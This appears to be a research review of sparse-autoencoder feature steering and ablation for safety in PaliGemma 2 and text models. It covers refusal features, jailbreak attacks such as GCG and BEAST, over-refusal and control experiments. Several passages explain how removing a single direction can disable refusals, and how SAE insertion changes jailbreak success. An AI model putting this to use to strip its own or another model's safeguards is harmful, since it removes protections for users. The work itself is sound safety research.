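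REINS suppresses harmful features and strengthens refusal features, and neither step was adequate alone. When Ding and colleagues only suppressed harmful features, many answers became safe without becoming refusals. Strengthening only the refusal features left many harmful answers. The first result may be the best available hint about PaliGemma 2. Removing a direction that supports harmful content could well produce vague or evasive answers in that model too, particularly because it had little refusal training.

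The suppressed features were also less specific than a category label suggests. For a request about money laundering, REINS selected features associated with buying drugs and looking up private addresses. This is another reason not to take the category names of the PaliGemma 2 features literally.

Zeroing 14 random features left the harmful rate at 90.4%. This is some evidence that small edits don't make open-ended answers look safer by accident, though zeroing rarely active features is a much milder edit than the projection in the PaliGemma 2 experiment.

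Results were worse for smaller models. With a 2-billion-parameter version of the same model, harmful answers fell from 88.7% to 24.8%, but collapsed output rose from zero to 12.8%. With the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, harmful answers fell only from 82.0% to 51.7%, and 8.0% of outputs collapsed. PaliGemma 2's backbone is in this size range, so checking for collapse seems even more necessary there.

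The size of the gain also depends on the judge. Two other judges put the harmful rate with REINS at 25% and 20%, close to GPT-4o-mini's 26%. But they were much more lenient about unsteered models. Averaged over nine of these, GPT-4o-mini labeled 73% of answers harmful, compared with 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 46% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the two judges were similarly lenient about this model's original answers, their ratings would show a fall of less than 64 points.

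Ding and colleagues compared REINS only with other SAE methods, with no dense baseline, so it isn't clear whether the dictionary was needed. The CC-Delta results suggest that the dictionary's advantage over dense steering varies a lot between models.

### When suppressing a harm-related feature makes a model less safe

Another SAE method in the REINS experiments suppresses 40 features that are more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Ding and colleagues adapted it from O'Brien and colleagues, although the original method strengthened refusal features. The selection rule is similar to the firing comparison in MMDiff.

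On GUISE, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 90% to 65%. Collapsed output accounted for about three quarters of the drop, and clear refusals became slightly less common. On AdvBench, a set of more direct harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 49% to 67%, while zeroing random features changed it by only 3 percentage points.

A likely explanation is that some of the suppressed features help to trigger refusals. On GUISE, the model hardly ever refused even before suppression, so its refusal rate could not fall much further. On AdvBench, about half of its answers were safe before suppression, so more of them could become unsafe. The researchers also used different harmless prompts to select the features for AdvBench, which may account for part of the difference.

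In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) found single features that most refusals in small text models depended on. The highest share for one feature was 82.5% of refusals, counting only the prompts on which that feature was active.

A single feature can therefore have a large effect, which makes the 28-point effect in PaliGemma 2 more believable. It also means that choosing the wrong feature could be harmful in a model with substantial refusal training, because a feature that triggers refusals would also pass MMDiff's firing filter.

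### Can refusal depend on one feature and many components?

Other evidence seems to suggest the opposite. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in four text models depends on 28% to 48% (36% on average) of the attention and MLP blocks before a chosen layer. Intervening on this subset reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of intervening directly on the residual stream.

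Siu and colleagues call this subset sparse, but whether it is depends on the unit counted. In Gemma 2 2B, it contains 13 blocks, almost half of those before the chosen layer but a quarter of the 52 in the whole model. Each block is also large, with thousands of neurons in every MLP. The roughly 100 refusal neurons per model that Li and colleagues found in vision-language models could be a tiny share of all neurons and still be spread over many blocks.

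The two findings needn't conflict, because they describe different stages of the computation. Components write to the residual stream, and a feature is a pattern in the sum of what they wrote. Suppose 13 blocks each add one unit along a refusal direction $v$, and the model refuses when the total is above 9:

$$x \cdot v = \sum_{c=1}^{13} 1 = 13.$$

In this example, refusal is spread over 13 components but depends on a single direction. Silencing one block leaves a total of 12 along that direction, and the model still refuses. Removing the direction after the components' outputs are summed leaves 0, and the model complies.

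This works only if the removal comes after most of the writing or, as in the PaliGemma 2 experiment, at every layer.

The example also simplifies real models by assuming that all the blocks write along one shared direction and that one SAE feature captures it. In Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini, the blocks outside the selected subset had almost no effect on refusal, but they reproduced 18% of the full effect in Mistral Small 3.2 and 35% in Qwen3-4B. Some models therefore have a partial backup, and removing one feature might have less effect in them.

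The results also conflict less than they first appear to. The 82.5% is the best result for any single feature, on the prompts where it was active, so it is weak evidence about a typical feature. A model could use different features to refuse different kinds of request. Refusal as a whole would then depend on many features, even if most individual refusals depended on one. Refusals in the six VLSBench categories could likewise depend on different features.

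CC-Delta's need for tens to hundreds of features is also compatible with this, since it uses one fixed vector intended to work against many jailbreaks and requests. REINS suppresses only 12 features, which it selects separately for each prompt. The number of features an intervention needs probably depends on how varied the requests are and how well it can select features.

### What doesn't carry over to requests with images

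In all of these text experiments, the prompt contains the harmful request, even if a story surrounds it. CC-Delta needs the same harmful words with and without a jailbreak, so in its current form it can't select features from VLSBench prompts, which contain no such request.

The idea behind it could still work if researchers selected features by comparing activations on the words of an MSSBench question across its safe and unsafe images. Any consistent difference would have to come from the image, whereas a difference between unsafe and ordinary requests could have other causes.

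The REINS gate would need changes too. It averages features over all the prompt's tokens, and PaliGemma 2 at 448 pixels receives 1,024 image tokens and perhaps ten words of text. About 99% of the average would come from image positions, where an unmodified text dictionary fits worst. Averaging over only the text positions would avoid this, but the gate would then depend on how much information about the image's harmful content had reached those positions.

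Thresholds and strengths are also unlikely to transfer unchanged. D'Incà and colleagues found that adding an image, whatever it shows, shifts the model's state along a text-derived refusal direction. A strength that works on text could be too high or too low once an image is present.

Side effects were also measured only on text. MMLU, IFEval and MT-Bench contain no images, so an intervention could leave all three scores unchanged and still make a model worse at reading signs or locating objects. The over-refusal tests in these experiments contain no images either.

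## Tests of whether feature ablation can be trusted

Removing one direction from PaliGemma 2 lowers attack success by 28 points, but this does not prove that the model has a "self-harm feature" that makes it unsafe. The feature might exist only in one trained dictionary, or it might respond to danger without controlling the answer. Removing it might also damage abilities that no one tested, or the editing procedure might change answers whatever feature it targets. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, though mostly in other models.

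### Would another training run find the same feature?

SAEs are usually initialized randomly, and a different random seed produces a different dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* credits Paulo and Belrose with finding that many features of one SAE have no close counterpart in another trained on the same data. Reconstruction quality doesn't reveal these differences. In one of the paper's own settings, all five SAEs left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance unexplained, yet their features often differed.

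The paper tests whether zeroing a feature and zeroing its closest match in another SAE have the same effect. It uses two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with 2,560 matched pairs in each setting. If the two removals change the encoder's output by $\delta$ and $\delta'$, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2},$$

summed over images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

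| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when the matches were shuffled among trained features, so the agreement is real. But researchers can't assume it holds for any particular feature. Replacing the single match with a combination of features from the second SAE hardly helped, so the failures don't seem to come mainly from one SAE splitting a feature that the other keeps whole.

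Two features can also point in similar directions and still have different effects, because they fire on different tokens. At the edited layer, the error equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activation strengths across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $r = 1$, $c = 0.93$ and identical activation patterns ($\rho = 1$), the error is 0.14 and the pair would pass at this layer. If $\rho$ falls to 0.9, the error rises to 0.33 and the pair fails.

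Batra and colleagues got much better agreement with MMDiff. Their two training runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93, and only 0.44% of features moved to a different place in the dictionary. But both runs started from the same Gemma Scope dictionary, which makes agreement much easier to reach. For example, features that never fire during retraining agree perfectly because neither run changes them.

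Features that drift at random can look stable across runs. Suppose two runs start a feature from the same direction, and each moves it in an unrelated way until its cosine with that direction is $c$. The cosine between the two results is then about $c^2$. If $c = 0.964$ in each run, that cosine is about 0.93, even if the runs have nothing in common beyond the starting direction.

MMDiff selects features that moved a lot, with a cosine of at most 0.881 to the text dictionary. If two training runs moved a feature that far in unrelated directions, the cosine between the two results would be about 0.78. A cosine well above 0.78 for the selected features would be good evidence that multimodal training rotates them in a reproducible way. The average over the whole dictionary can't show this, because most features moved less.

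The best reply to the seed problem is that directional ablation doesn't use the encoder, so differences in when two features fire don't affect the removal. If the model's state contains a component along one run's direction, projecting out a direction with a cosine of 0.93 to it removes 86% of that component's squared length. The error at the edited layer is about 0.14, within the limit used for the image encoders. In addition, someone who only wants a safer model needs just one direction that works, even if another run wouldn't find it. Seed dependence is a bigger problem for the claim that the direction is a natural part of the model.

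### Detecting an attack is different from controlling the answer

SAE features can be very good detectors. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses them to find adversarial images, which contain small changes that make a model describe something other than what the picture shows. Its method, SAEgis, trains SAEs on the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and ranks features by how much more strongly and widely they fire on attacked images than on clean ones. It keeps the top 256 features and counts how many are active per image token. It flags an image if this count exceeds a threshold that only 2% of clean calibration images exceed.

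When the features came from one dataset and the test images from another, combining three layers gave an average F1 score of 94.4, compared with 82.2 for a similar method that used dense internal states. Within a single dataset, the dense method scored slightly higher (98.0 versus 97.3), so the dictionary mainly helped with unfamiliar images.

SAEgis doesn't remove any features, so its results don't show whether the 256 features cause the wrong descriptions. When the researchers chose features using one attack method and tested them on two newer ones, features from the first layer of the image encoder still detected 83% to 98% of attacked images, while features from the projector detected only 28% to 58%. They suspect that the early layer picks up textures and edges that different attacks share. If some of the 256 features only detect unusual textures, removing them could leave the attack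 intact.

This doesn't matter for a detector, since an application can reject the flagged image. But SAEgis needed at least 128 features for stable recall, so its results provide little evidence about single features, even for detection.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested whether features that detect a name also control the output of GPT-2, a small text model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with the right name. An SAE trained on a late layer had features that fired much more strongly for one name than for others. Removing one such feature lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7 logits, but removing fifteen at once still left 98% of the answers correct.

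A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two answers, so a fall of 0.7 roughly halves the odds. The original preference averaged 3.7 logits, or odds of about 40 to 1. Halving those odds to 20 to 1 is a real causal effect, but accuracy doesn't change because the top answer stays the same. Attack success can also miss such effects, because it changes only when the judge's verdict on an answer switches between safe and unsafe.

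More selective features also tended to have less causal effect, with a correlation of −0.56. This result comes from one narrow task in a very small model, but it agrees with the PaliGemma 2 results, where a feature's odds ratio was almost unrelated to its effect on attack success.

Munigety also changed the names, content words and phrasing of the prompts. The features' causal effects weakened substantially even where their firing patterns didn't. MMDiff's neutral-prompt filter tests only whether a feature still fires, so it doesn't show that removing the feature would work equally well on differently worded requests.

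Removing the six reported PaliGemma 2 features changed the model's answers, so the simplest version of this objection does not apply to them. It is still uncertain whether they control the behavior that their labels describe.

### Side effects that the tests may miss

Predicting side effects from a feature's basic statistics would let researchers discard bad candidates before running resource-intensive tests. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested this idea on 300 features in each of four text models. Duan added each feature's direction to the residual stream, then measured how consistently this shifted the model's output across contexts and how many features in a later layer changed for a given effect on the output.

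A simple regression then predicted both from statistics available in advance, such as how crowded the dictionary is around the feature's direction and which other features fire at the same time. The reason this might work is that, for a small intervention of strength $\alpha$, the change in a later feature $j$ is approximately

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla u_j(x) \cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla u_j(x)$ is the direction in which feature $j$ is most sensitive. If many later features are sensitive along $v$, adding $v$ disturbs all of them.

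Duan's predictions beat simpler ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature fires. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean did better on new text in both consistency and disturbance to other features. The improvement was mainly in consistency in Pythia-70M and in disturbance in Llama 3.1 8B. Results were weakest in Gemma 2 2B, the text model behind PaliGemma 2, where only disturbance improved, and only partially.

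The experiment also added directions instead of removing them. Removing a direction by projection sets the multiplier $\alpha$ to $-(x \cdot v)$, which varies from token to token and can be large enough to make the approximation poor. The same geometry should still matter, so this kind of screening could be a low-compute first filter for the 1,061 safety candidates. It couldn't replace tests on images, since all the contexts were short passages from Wikipedia.

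A robot-control experiment shows how bad an undetected side effect could be. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) zeroed one SAE feature at a time in the model π0.5 while a simulated robot performed tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. π0.5 turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, using a PaliGemma backbone to process the images and text and a separate "action expert" to generate the movements.

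| Part of the model | Success before | Success after zeroing one top-ranked feature | Success after zeroing one random active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma backbone | 97% | 94% to 97% | 95.8% to 96.3% |
| Action expert | 96.4% | 0% to 15% | 73% to 96% |

The ranges cover averages at four layers and, for the top-ranked features, three ranking methods. Some methods ranked features higher if they changed when the robot grasped or released an object, so a researcher could easily have labeled one a "grasping feature" and taken the collapse as confirmation. But when Jin and colleagues removed features selected for one task and tested the model on another, success fell by almost the same amount, so the features apparently support movement in general.

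This is a serious warning against inferring specificity from a large effect, but the same damage may be less likely in PaliGemma 2. The action expert's dictionaries have only 1,024 features, and at one layer only about 150 of them ever fired. Each feature therefore probably represents much more of the model's state than one of the 16,384 features in a PaliGemma 2 dictionary.

Side effects can also go unnoticed when a test has only two outcomes. In two of the bowl tasks, amplifying a single feature by 50% made the robot lift the bowl 6 to 7 centimeters higher on average, but every attempt still succeeded. One of the two features came from the random sample. The success rate alone would not have shown the change. Yes/no questions can similarly hide damage to a model's written answers.

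### When the intervention itself changes the model

An SAE doesn't reconstruct the model's state exactly. If $x$ is the state, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $e$ the remaining error, then $x = \hat{x} + e$. One way to remove a feature is to replace the state with the SAE's output, minus that feature:

$$x' = \hat{x} - h_f v = x - e - h_f v.$$

Removing the feature and the error together makes it impossible to tell which of them changed the answer. Ordinary zeroing avoids this problem because it subtracts only the feature's contribution from the original state.

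Jin and colleagues removed features by ordinary zeroing, but they also tested replacing the state with the SAE's output without removing any feature. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, another robot-control model, this replacement reduced success from 68% to 0%, even though the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance. The remaining 0.1% corresponds to an error of about 3% of the typical distance from the average state. OpenVLA chooses each movement as a sequence of seven tokens, so small errors can change a token and then accumulate over many movements. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer tested.

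Inserting an SAE can also make a model look safer. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) placed one SAE in a middle layer of each of six text models, including Gemma 2 2B, and removed no features. They tested two attacks, GCG and BEAST, which append an optimized string of text to a harmful request. With the SAE in place, GCG's median attack success was 19.05%, down from 55.0%, and BEAST's was 9.7%, about half of its original 19.35%. They write in the main text that they optimized the strings against whichever version of the model they were attacking, but in a figure caption they describe the lower numbers as transferred attacks.

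The 36-point fall under GCG is larger than any single-feature effect in PaliGemma 2. If a study ran an SAE this way and also removed a "harm feature", a gain from inserting the SAE could be mistaken for an effect of removing the feature. In Gemma 2 9B, the effect on transferred attacks depended on how much the SAE compressed the state. The attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with 11 active features per token, 21.2% with 310, and 77.3% with no SAE.

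These attack strings are probably easy to disrupt, so the result may not carry over to ordinary unsafe requests. Saiyed and colleagues found that insertion at some layers increased the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts without an added string. The share rose to 12.2% at layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B and to 23.9% at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B.

Ablation can also make a feature look unimportant when it isn't, because other parts of the model may make up for its removal. Suppose a feature adds 4 units along direction $v$, and a later layer adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 5. Normally, that layer adds 1 unit. If a researcher zeroes the feature, the later layer adds 5 units and the total is still 5, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the feature does nothing.

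In compensation, a later layer changes what it writes after the removal, whereas in redundancy the model already had a second copy of what was removed. Removing one component has little effect in either case, so success rates alone can't distinguish them. Measuring how much each later layer writes along $v$ before and after the removal could, since only compensation would increase that amount.

Jin and colleagues have some evidence that one or both occur in the PaliGemma backbone of π0.5. Zeroing one random active feature at the backbone's first layer lowered success by 0.7 points on average. If the damage simply added up, zeroing 16 would lower success by about 11 points, but it lowered it by 46 on average over four groups of tasks. This isn't proof of a backup system, because small disturbances that are harmless individually could also accumulate until they cross a threshold.

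Directional ablation, as Batra and colleagues perform it, avoids reconstruction error because the SAE's output never enters the model. It also prevents the model from compensating along the removed direction at text positions, so in the example above it would remove the replacement 5 units as well. A later layer could still write a replacement along a different direction.

This edit is a larger intervention than ordinary zeroing, with more risk of side effects. Running ordinary zeroing on the same requests would show how much of the 28-point fall requires the stronger edit.

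### Controls for a convincing safety ablation

A convincing experiment would need at least the following controls, most of which the PaliGemma 2 safety test lacked.

- Random and matched directions. A random direction contains on average only 1/2,304 of the squared length of a PaliGemma 2 state, so removing it is a very mild edit. Matched directions should come from the same layer, fire about as often and remove about as much of the state, measured by the average of $(x \cdot v)^2$. If a safety direction chosen in advance beats 99 matched ones, the probability of that happening by luck is about 1%. If it was the best of many candidates, the controls need the same selection step.

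- Held-out items. Researchers should choose the feature on one set of unsafe requests and report its effect on another. Some of the test requests should come from a different benchmark, with different images and phrasing.

- Several judges. In a test with ready-made jailbreak prompts, Saiyed and colleagues found that inserting an SAE lowered mean attack success by 7 points according to one classifier and 3 according to another, while a search for refusal phrases found no meaningful difference. People should also label a sample of answers, with separate categories for refusals, misunderstandings and garbled text.

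- An over-refusal set with images, such as MOSSBench. With its 300 items, finding no new refusals would limit the true rate to about 1% with 95% confidence.

- Open-ended capability tests. The model should write full answers to ordinary questions about images before and after the removal. These should cover reading, counting and describing scenes, because a direction may support an ability that has no obvious connection to safety.

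- Several seeds. For the dictionary, this means starting from independently trained text SAEs and repeating the whole selection, then comparing what the resulting removals do to the same requests. If the model samples its answers at random, each request also needs several answers.

Only the control that varies the dictionary seed requires new training. The others need more runs of a small model and some human reading, so most groups that can run the original experiment can run them too.
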